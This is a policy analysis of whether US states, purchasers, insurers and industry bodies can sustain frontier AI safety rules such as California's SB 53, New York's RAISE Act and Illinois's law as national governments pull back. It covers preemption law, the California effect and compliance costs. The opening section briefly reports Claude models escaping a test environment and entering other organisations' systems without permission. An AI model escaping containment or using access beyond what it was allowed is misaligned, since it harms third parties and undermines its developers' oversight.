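# Whether states, cities and institutions can sustain AI safety rules when national governments retreat

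## What retreat means and which bodies can still set AI safety rules

AI safety rules require companies that build artificial intelligence to assess how dangerous a system is, disclose what they find, report accidents, submit to audits, or limit a system that is too dangerous. They apply mainly to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and to the most capable general-purpose models those companies train. The main concern is severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or a developer being unable to control its model. Milder losses of control have already happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, as Mascellino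 recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Rules on bias, copyright or children's chatbots are separate, though legislators often put them in the same bills.

In 2023 national governments seemed the obvious bodies to write AI safety rules, because companies sell their models everywhere and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Since 2025 several of those governments have pulled back, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the largest developers. It is unclear whether rules made below the national level can last without national backing, and the answer depends partly on what "retreat" and "last" mean.

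Much of the legislation depends on the definition of *frontier model*. In the state laws it means, broadly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amount of computing used in training is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. As training methods improve, however, a later model can be just as capable with fewer operations and fall below the threshold.

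### Four national retreats

Retreat here means that a national government repeals, abandons or delays binding safety duties. The four cases people usually cite differ in severity.

In the United States, President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The order included testing and reporting requirements for AI developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes, but these were a small part of a long document. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy texts, classes the order as applying primarily to government. The main requirement for companies was to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. State legislators later used the same threshold.

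Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill from 2022, would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems. It died in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Provinces kept their own powers, which Québec had already used to pass a privacy law covering some automated decisions.

The European Union has kept its AI Act but sought to delay parts of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to frontier safety, had applied since August 2025, and the proposal left them largely unchanged. "Retreat" therefore overstates what the EU did on frontier models.

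In the United Kingdom the government had nothing to repeal. In July 2024 ministers promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. By mid-2025 they had put it off in favour of a later, broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

These governments mostly left a gap that other bodies with the power to legislate could fill. The US government also tried to stop the states from filling it. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, under which a federal task force is to challenge state AI laws and states may lose broadband money. A state needs only the will to legislate when the federal government merely withdraws, but when it opposes state laws, the state also needs lawyers and perhaps a budget that can do without some federal grants.

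### The June 2026 order

Washington has since partly reversed its retreat. According to Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, the cause was a new kind of model, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text is narrower than press accounts, which often describe it as asking companies to submit their models for review.

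The order gives commands only to federal officials. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, in consultation with other offices, to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that process, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model in progress is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

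The 30 days fall before the developer's planned release to those trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The federal test considers only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The federal threshold is secret, while the states' threshold is a published number. "Frontier model" therefore refers to different sets of systems in federal and state documents.

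Companies that do not take part face no penalty. The closing clause of Section 3 also bars officials from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not stop Congress or a state from creating such a requirement. The order contains no provision on state AI laws and mentions state authorities only as possible recipients of cyber-defence tools.

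Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In his column *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw "a new pivot toward oversight" of the most powerful models, at least for national security. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) presented the same order as a way to postpone the decision. The drafting history supports Axios' reading. Trump had called off an earlier version in May, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 between the two versions. The order left developers' obligations unchanged, although the administration's attention had shifted.

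Outsiders cannot judge how the framework works either. An official said in early August that it was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

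A second federal step followed on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is broader than the June order, as it also covers biological and chemical threats and whether models behave as their developers intend. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In September,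 Congress still had only drafts of binding law. One would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Which government can overrule which

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution gives priority over state law to the Constitution, treaties, and statutes that Congress passes within its powers. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, courts apply the federal one. Lawyers call this *preemption*. They also use the term when a state overrides a city's law, which is easier because cities have only the powers their state grants them.

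Preemption can be express or implied. It is express when Congress writes it into the statute, as in the federal cigarette labeling law, which forbids states to require their own health warnings on the pack. It is implied when the statute has no such clause, or an incomplete one, and a court infers preemption. A court may find that federal regulation fills a whole field, such as the radiation safety of nuclear plants. It may also find that state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

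The last of these is the least predictable. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court ruled that a local-law duty to install airbags would take away that choice. By the same reasoning, a federal AI statute that does not mention the states could still override a state duty that closed off an option Congress meant to leave to developers.

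Preemption also comes in two strengths. A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states can exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A federal *ceiling* forbids stricter state rules, as with the cigarette labels. Many drafts mix the two by subject. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would set a ceiling on development only. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models but let them regulate how people use those models. For a state with strict rules, the choice between floor and ceiling may matter more than what the federal statute requires. California would lose nothing under even a weak federal floor, but a weak federal ceiling could leave Californians with less protection than no federal law at all.

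An executive order cannot strike down a state statute by itself. It is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the Supreme Court held in 1952, in the case over President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, that the power to issue one must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. A president can tell the attorney general to sue a state, tell agencies to attach conditions to grants where the statute behind the money allows it, or tell a regulator to use powers that Congress has already given it. To get a state statute struck down, the administration has to persuade a judge. The Justice Department has tried this at least once, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

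Even where Congress has passed no law, a separate doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, limits state laws that burden trade between states. In Canada, much as in the United States, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting provincial one. The EU's AI Act generally bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them.

### Four channels and three tests

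Legislation is only one way to put a duty on an AI developer. Four channels are open to bodies other than a national government.

| Channel | Who imposes the duty | On whom | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | A legislature and governor; the attorney general enforces | Large frontier developers, for most duties | Civil penalties |
| Public purchasing | A state agency, city or public university, as a customer | Companies that want its contract | Loss of the contract, sometimes exclusion from later ones |
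| Insurance | An insurer, as a condition of cover | Developers, or businesses that use AI, that buy the policy | Higher premiums, refusal to renew, or an unpaid claim |
| Industry bodies | Companies themselves, by membership or joint pledge | Members and signatories only | Criticism; at most, loss of membership |

Only a state law binds an unwilling company. The other three work through something the company wants, so their strength depends on how much the company wants it. A developer with a thousand large customers can do without one city's business. Purchasing does have a legal advantage, because under the market participant doctrine a government acting as a buyer escapes some of the limits that bind it as a regulator. Cities will probably have to rely on purchasing, since few have the power or the staff to regulate a frontier developer directly.

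To say that states or institutions can *sustain* AI safety rules is to claim that the rules pass three tests.

1. The rule stays in force. No court, legislature or later official repeals it, suspends it or guts it.
2. Somebody enforces it. That means checking whether developers comply and imposing a consequence on those that do not.
3. It changes what developers do. A company assesses, discloses or holds back something that it otherwise would not have.

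The 2023 executive order failed the first test in under fifteen months because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. A state statute is harder to undo because repealing it also requires a legislature. The June 2026 framework may well stay in force for years, but it cannot pass the second test because a developer cannot breach a voluntary framework.

The third test is the hardest to apply because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, before any state required one. A framework published today is therefore weak evidence that a state law works. Better evidence would be a company adding something only after a law required it, or reporting an incident that it had earlier kept quiet.

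A rule can also pass one test and fail another. Company lawyers may insist on complying with a law that no attorney general has ever enforced, and a state might collect every fine it is owed without changing how companies behave, if paying is cheaper than complying. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the three state laws cap liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of just over $500 million, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Fines of that size will not deter much by themselves, so if the laws change conduct, it will probably be through publicity, lawsuits or cautious company lawyers.

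## The case that states and institutions can sustain the rules

Backers of the state laws argue that a few large states can set terms for an industry that sells to the whole country, and that nobody else is going to. They do not rest their case on fines of $3 million, which would be a weak basis for it. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, the first of the three laws, told a Washington conference in February 2026 that the states had to step in because Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law, net neutrality rules or protections for minors on social media (Route Fifty, *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*, 2026). Illinois governor JB Pritzker gave much the same reason when he signed the third law in July, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were "captive to special interests"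 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

State attorneys general, who enforce these laws, argue mainly that states can respond quickly to new risks. In 2025 forty of them, from states as different as Tennessee and Vermont, opposed a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. That November, 36 signed another letter, against putting a ban in the annual defence bill. They warned that sweeping preemption could stop states from responding quickly, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). But the harms they listed were mostly scams and chatbots that feed delusions or behave inappropriately with children, so the letter is better evidence of support for consumer rules than for frontier safety rules. The vote in Illinois is more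 direct evidence of support for frontier rules, since the House passed the frontier bill unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

Industry commonly objects that fifty states will write fifty different laws. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, accepted on NPR in December 2025 that this could in theory hamstring development, but said "that's not what we have" (KAXE, *President Trump moves to block state AI laws*, 2025). So far he has been right about frontier models. New York copied much of its final text directly from California's law (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026), and Illinois built on both. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence AI companies can't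 comply with existing laws.

### The California effect

The economic part of the case comes from David Vogel, a retired Berkeley professor who coined the term *California effect* for firms' tendency to apply a large state's strict rule everywhere because making separate versions costs more. His main example is car exhaust. Congress let California set tighter limits than the federal ones, and carmakers that wanted to sell there found it simpler to build all their cars to the Californian standard. Vogel told Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.*, that German manufacturers, who depended on Californian buyers, then pressed the European Commission in the 1970s for rules as close as possible to California's. The rule therefore spread through both the firms' production and their lobbying.

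Vogel's account does not settle when this should happen. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, tried to answer that in *Exporting Standards* (2014). It concerns the European Union's influence on world markets, but it sets out five conditions for any jurisdiction, all of which must hold.

The first argument is market size, because a firm weighs what a market is worth against the cost of meeting its rules. American carmakers ignored an EU directive on recyclable car parts because they sold almost no cars in the EU, while Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many, adapted. Lawmakers in Illinois estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws hold a fifth of the US population but about 40 percent of the US AI market. Even if the true share is half that, no leading developer would give it up to avoid publishing a safety framework.

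The jurisdiction also needs the capacity to regulate, meaning expert staff and the power to impose serious penalties, above all shutting violators out of its market. This is the condition the states meet least well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, ranked California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. But Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the same institution, doubt that the states have the capacity and understanding to enforce the laws they have passed, and note that neither the California nor the New York law gives officials a method for analysing the incident reports they receive. New York's original bill would also have barred developers from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks, but the final version dropped that provision.

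The rules also have to be strict, because a product that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. With no binding federal rule, even a modest state law is the strictest in the country. Bradford adds that when two jurisdictions are each tougher on a different point, a firm that can't split its product may end up with a combination tougher than either wanted. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring recommends a similar approach, with a single programme for all three states and incident response built around the shortest deadline.

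The fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot move away. Consumers move much less easily than capital. A shipping company can change the flag its ships sail under, but a firm that wants Californian customers has to sell to them in California. The frontier laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so a developer could not escape them by moving its head office to Texas. Bores offers a precedent in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*: New York imposed cybersecurity duties on its financial firms, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, which the California and New York laws also cover, because only the company's offices and staff tie them to a state.

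The last condition is that the product is hard to split between markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) treats this condition as the most important to the analysis. The obstacle may be legal: when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere. It may also be technical or financial, as with farmers who would need separate fields, equipment and storage to grow both modified and unmodified crops. Where splitting is easy, the effect stops at the border. Film distributors coded DVDs by region, and employers pay different minimum wages in different countries. Car emissions are Vogel's best example of the effect, but Bradford counts them as divisible because manufacturers now fit different technology for different regions. The example may have held only while making two versions of a car cost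 more than making one.

### Why a frontier model seems to fit

A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and then sells access to it everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) apply this to the EU's AI Act and argue that the cost of offering separate versions depends on when they have to diverge. If a rule changes something fundamental early in development, the developer has to maintain two technology stacks, which the paper calls "early forking", and one compliant version for everybody may be cheaper. If a filter added at the end is enough to comply, the developer can switch it on only in the states that require it.

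By that test, the main duties in the state laws are very hard to split by state. They apply to the whole model, requiring its developer to assess its catastrophic risks, protect its weights from theft and publish a framework. A developer cannot secure the weights for Californians only, and anyone in Ohio can read a framework that California made it publish. For this reason the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a de facto national compliance standard. Incident reports are easier to split, because they go to state officials and a developer could keep them from the other 47 states.

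Developers have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' requirements. About a month earlier, an OpenAI representative had told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel", and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. This looks a lot like what the German carmakers did. But the leading developers' first frameworks predate the state laws, and so do the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which start at a lower computing threshold. Some of what looks like a California effect could therefore be a Brussels effect, or something developers would have done without either set of rules.

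The wider evidence is mixed too. On cars, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with Vogel's account: developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission rules tend to have stricter rules themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at the cost of complying with pollution rules in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The likely reason is that most of this spending is on factories, and cleaning up a factory in California gives companies no reason to clean up one in Ohio. The effect works through products, so it is more likely to spread rules on the models companies sell than rules on how they train them, unless training and product are as hard to separate as assumed in the argument above.

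In the car case, California could set stricter limits because Congress had given it an exemption, a point supporters of state AI laws rarely dwell on. The case shows how far a state rule can spread with federal permission, but it is much weaker evidence of what a state can do when Washington is trying to stop it.

### Experiment and redundancy

Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for state experiments in a 1932 dissent. The Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make ice, and Brandeis objected that a state should be free to serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Butler applies the idea to AI, arguing that regulators of a complex system should start small, see what works and revise. The frontier laws have developed this way. California's governor vetoed a broad bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener then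 introduced the narrower SB 53, New York added an office that can write further transparency rules, and Illinois added yearly outside audits.

This argument for state experiments is in tension with the California effect. If developers apply one state's rule everywhere, nobody can compare results in California with results in a state that lacks the rule, and the rest of the country bears the rule's burdens. A stronger California effect therefore weakens the case for state experiments. States can still learn from one another over time, with each legislature correcting the last one's law, but only if their laws differ somewhat.

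Redundancy could help sustain the rules, because no single official can end three state statutes, a set of purchasing contracts and the terms of an insurance policy. Suppose, for illustration, that state law, public purchasing, insurance and industry bodies each have an even chance of collapsing within ten years. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is one in sixteen. But the assumption of independence is weak. One act of Congress could displace all three state laws at once, and buyers and insurers who had relied on documents produced under those laws would then know less about what they were buying or covering. Redundancy also helps little if only the weakest channel survives.

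### Rules that only have to last until Congress acts

Many of the people who defend state laws would be glad to see a good federal law replace them. Bores told NPR that a national standard was the simple answer to a patchwork of state laws, and included one in a congressional campaign platform. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote to Congress that the best framework would preempt the states in most areas and let their attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards, but that preempting them before such a framework exists would be a mistake. New York, following California, can designate a federal standard as equivalent to its own, so that companies can comply with the state rule by meeting the federal one.

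On this modest version, a state law succeeds if it holds long enough to shape its replacement. It might do so by putting pressure on Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) expects that a patchwork of state laws, or a de facto national standard, would eventually push the federal government to pass a robust, harmonised standard. A state law might also supply the text. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and the 10^26 threshold has already moved the other way, from a federal order into state law. State legislators might also go on to write the federal law themselves. In November 2026 Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in the House. Wiener wants a strong federal regulator with testing and audit powers and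 opposes broad preemption, but is only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

This version has some historical support. Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in an analysis of the proposed moratorium. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate unless it regulates private conduct itself. But a federal rule can meet that requirement and still be much weaker than the state laws it displaces.

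### Duties that no election repeals

The private version of the case relies on buyers, insurers and auditors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed its fullest form, which they call regulatory markets. In their proposal, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to act as regulators. Developers must buy oversight from one of these firms, which compete on method and price. To stop them competing on leniency, government checks their results and can withdraw a licence. The scheme appeals because private firms can hire experts and change their methods faster than an agency can. But it still needs a government to issue the licences and make developers buy oversight, and a newly elected government can reverse both.

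From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The NYU Stern Center replies that the requirement will help create the missing expertise and standards. Supporters concede that the audit is modest. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI told Dougherty that a developer could do everything it promised in its framework, pass the audit, and still release something risky.

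The stronger claim is that once competent auditors exist, a hospital system or an insurer can ask to see a report before it signs a contract, even if Illinois repeals its law. None of the state sponsors treats private arrangements like this as a substitute for law. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and their Illinois counterpart Daniel Didech called for an independently verified pact among developers to pace the development of more powerful models, but stressed that it would not replace state or federal action (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

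### What each version predicts

The versions can fail separately, and the audit part of the private one has no direct test before 2028.

| Version | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| California effect | Developers run one programme nationwide and add safety steps after a state requires them | Separate versions for separate states, or models withdrawn from a state |
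| Laboratory | Legislatures revise their laws in the light of how earlier ones worked | Legislatures copy or cut provisions for reasons unrelated to results |
| Redundancy | When one channel fails, another keeps a similar duty alive | One federal act or political shift weakens several channels together |
| Modest | State laws stay in force until Congress acts, and the federal law keeps their main duties | Congress displaces them with something much weaker, or the states give way first |
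| Private | Buyers, insurers and auditors refuse contracts, cover or approval on safety grounds, even where no statute tells them to | They ask for little, or stop asking once the law lapses |

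## The case that only national rules will work

Two groups think only Congress can set workable rules for frontier AI, but they want Congress to do nearly opposite things. The White House, several members of Congress and much of the industry want light national rules and see the states as an obstacle. Some safety advocates and legal scholars want stricter rules than any state has passed, and doubt that a state could run them. OpenAI's lobbyists use arguments from both groups, since the limits of state governments are a reason for either kind of federal law.

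### The patchwork

President Trump argued for light rules in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups, said a Colorado law might force models to give false answers in the name of fairness, and objected to states regulating beyond their borders.

A company that sells in every state has to know every state's law. Where two laws differ, it must build two versions of its product or meet the stricter demand on each point, and even where they agree it may have to file two reports with two offices. Most of this cost is fixed. A lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand, so small firms pay more per sale. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion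 piece in Fortune, concludes that state laws favour the large companies they target, which already have compliance departments. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI bill, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* by Engine, a start-up lobby group.

How bad the patchwork looks depends on who is counting and which definition they use. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in early 2026 that fifty states were going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 bills, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a reply from the conservative Institute for Family Studies. His figure is close to the 2025 total in *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorts the laws by what they require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The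 State of State AI* uses a narrower definition, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites an even narrower one from the IAPP.

| Counter and period | What counts | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2025 | Anything related to AI, including study groups, budget items and driverless cars | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI | 210 | 20 |
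| MultiState, to November 2025 | Laws that put duties on private developers or users of AI | not given | 26 |
| IAPP, to July 2025 | General rules for private companies only | 56 | 6 |
| Hayden, 2023 to 2025 | Laws that regulate developers or users of AI | not given | 33, in 12 states |

The 1,200 figure is accurate, but most of those proposals failed or ask nothing of AI companies. Of the 136 laws MultiState had found by November 2025, 65 dealt with deepfakes and 19 only with the government's own use of AI. Lawmaking has also slowed a little. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states a year earlier.

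For frontier developers, the patchwork consists of three nearly uniform state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and found the same four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The documents are alike partly because the same few companies and experts advised many of the drafters. The three laws differ on details such as the deadline for reporting most incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California and Illinois.

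The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast, because new state laws don't have to match existing ones. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing if the developer had spent $100 million on computing for its models over the previous year. It would apply to companies that the three existing laws don't cover.

### What the cost estimates measure

The US Chamber of Commerce and two members of Congress have quoted an estimate that Colorado's AI law, which concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, would destroy 40,000 jobs. The estimate comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group. The report assumed a 1 percent rise in production costs in six sectors (finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal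 services) and used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate the effect on Colorado in 2030. It did not measure what firms would spend to comply, so the estimate is no evidence that the law would raise costs by 1 percent.

A separate estimate for AI developers is shakier. It relies on a finding that the amount raised in an average European venture deal fell by about 40 percent, relative to the United States, after the EU's privacy law took effect. Young and colleagues apply that 40 percent to venture capital in Colorado and estimate 764 fewer jobs. They then apply it to the growth of the state's whole technology sector and estimate 30,359 fewer.

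For the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the Colorado estimates to the whole country and calculated losses of 92,000 to 713,000 jobs. The higher number depends on a 1 percent fall in productivity. They call this fall a projection by the Common Sense Institute, but the institute's report treats it as an assumption taken from a study of Florida. Colorado has since narrowed the law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), so even a sound estimate would be out of date. The App Association (2025), a trade body, argues against state laws using another common figure, that compliance makes up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure comes from an EU-funded study.

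None of these numbers concerns frontier safety rules. The closest estimate is in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute. Under President Biden's order, the Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports from companies training very large models, and estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said that was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and got first-year estimates from 280 to 1,140 hours, but acknowledged that all such estimates were "heroic".

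If the highest answer is right and lawyers do all the work at $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for a privacy rule, the quarterly reports would cost about $115,000. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The true cost is surely higher, because the state laws require more than these reports and Illinois will add an audit. But even fifty times that amount would be about 1 percent of that company's revenue.

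The argument about small firms mostly doesn't apply to these laws either, because their heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers. It is stronger against rules on using AI. In a Chamber survey, a third of small businesses said they would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's, though the survey recorded only what owners expect to do. Large companies seem less troubled. An executive at the accounting firm KPMG said in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) that most large companies build one programme around national and international standards rather than tailoring it to each state.

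### One state deciding for everyone

A better argument for light national rules than cost is that one state should not set AI policy for the whole country. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made this argument in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, which opposed SB 1047 while it was before California's legislature. They argue that a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for everyone. How much risk to accept in return for faster progress is a political judgement, and most Americans have no vote in California. States could keep their own rules on how people use AI, in hiring or schools for example, but they think rules on the models themselves should be national, much as the country has one standard for electrical outlets.

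Another objection is that the California effect lets one state set rules for the whole country, and neither uniform state laws nor exemptions for small firms answer it. The American Mind's *We Shouldn't Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* concedes that SB 53 is tame but objects on the principle that no single state should hold the balance of national security. This objection is somewhat at odds with the patchwork argument, because developers who follow California's rules everywhere do not face fifty regimes. Both complaints can be true only if different states are strictest on different points.

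The obvious reply is that Congress can overrule California whenever it likes. Ball and Rozenshtein answered in 2024 that its silence might be a choice not to regulate, since a bipartisan Senate group had just given model safety rules low priority and neither presidential candidate was asking for them. That was a fair reading then, but it has become harder to defend since the Senate voted down a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Congress has now declined both to regulate frontier models and to stop the states from doing so.

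The argument about China would carry more weight if a state could delay an American release by months. None of the three laws requires approval before release, and CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Fortune's contributor notes that Chinese companies work under a single national rulebook, but concedes that Beijing's approach is hardly light. This supports having one national rulebook, which a strict federal law would provide as well as a lax one.

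### What a state cannot do

People who want stronger rules see that missing shutdown power as part of the problem. They also point to limited access to classified information. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which details are dangerous, and those are classified. Federal law already restricts who may communicate such data, and Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the law may apply to AI and displace state rules on nuclear and radiological risks. Ball and Rozenshtein also doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could hire people able to oversee frontier developers.

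Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes the same case in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026). He argues that a state acting alone can often do little except hold companies liable after the harm, whereas prevention takes expertise and classified systems that only Washington has. OpenAI would gain from having one regulator instead of several, but Lehane is right about the classified systems. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and no state has anything comparable.

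The federal government can also act where states can't. According to CSIS, it used its export powers on 12 June 2026 to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. States have no such powers. They can also do little about a foreign developer with no office or assets in the country, even if their laws formally apply, and they couldn't halt a model nationwide if something went badly wrong. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, therefore backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

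The bill would also go further than the audit in Illinois, which checks only that a developer follows its own safety framework. Every six months, federally licensed experts would have to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough. Safety advocates who had attacked an earlier draft supported this version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. These advocates want a strong federal law, but few would give up the state laws for a weak one.

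But federal capacity is no use unless somebody has a duty to use it. King concedes that there is "zero requirement of federal oversight" at present and that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand frontier models, which suggests that the administration did not take this for granted. The June directive shows that Washington can act fast, but it did so at its own discretion, whereas a state law at least obliges a company to report an incident. The federal government also faces some of the same limits as the states, since no government can recall a model's weights once a developer has put them on the internet for anyone to download.

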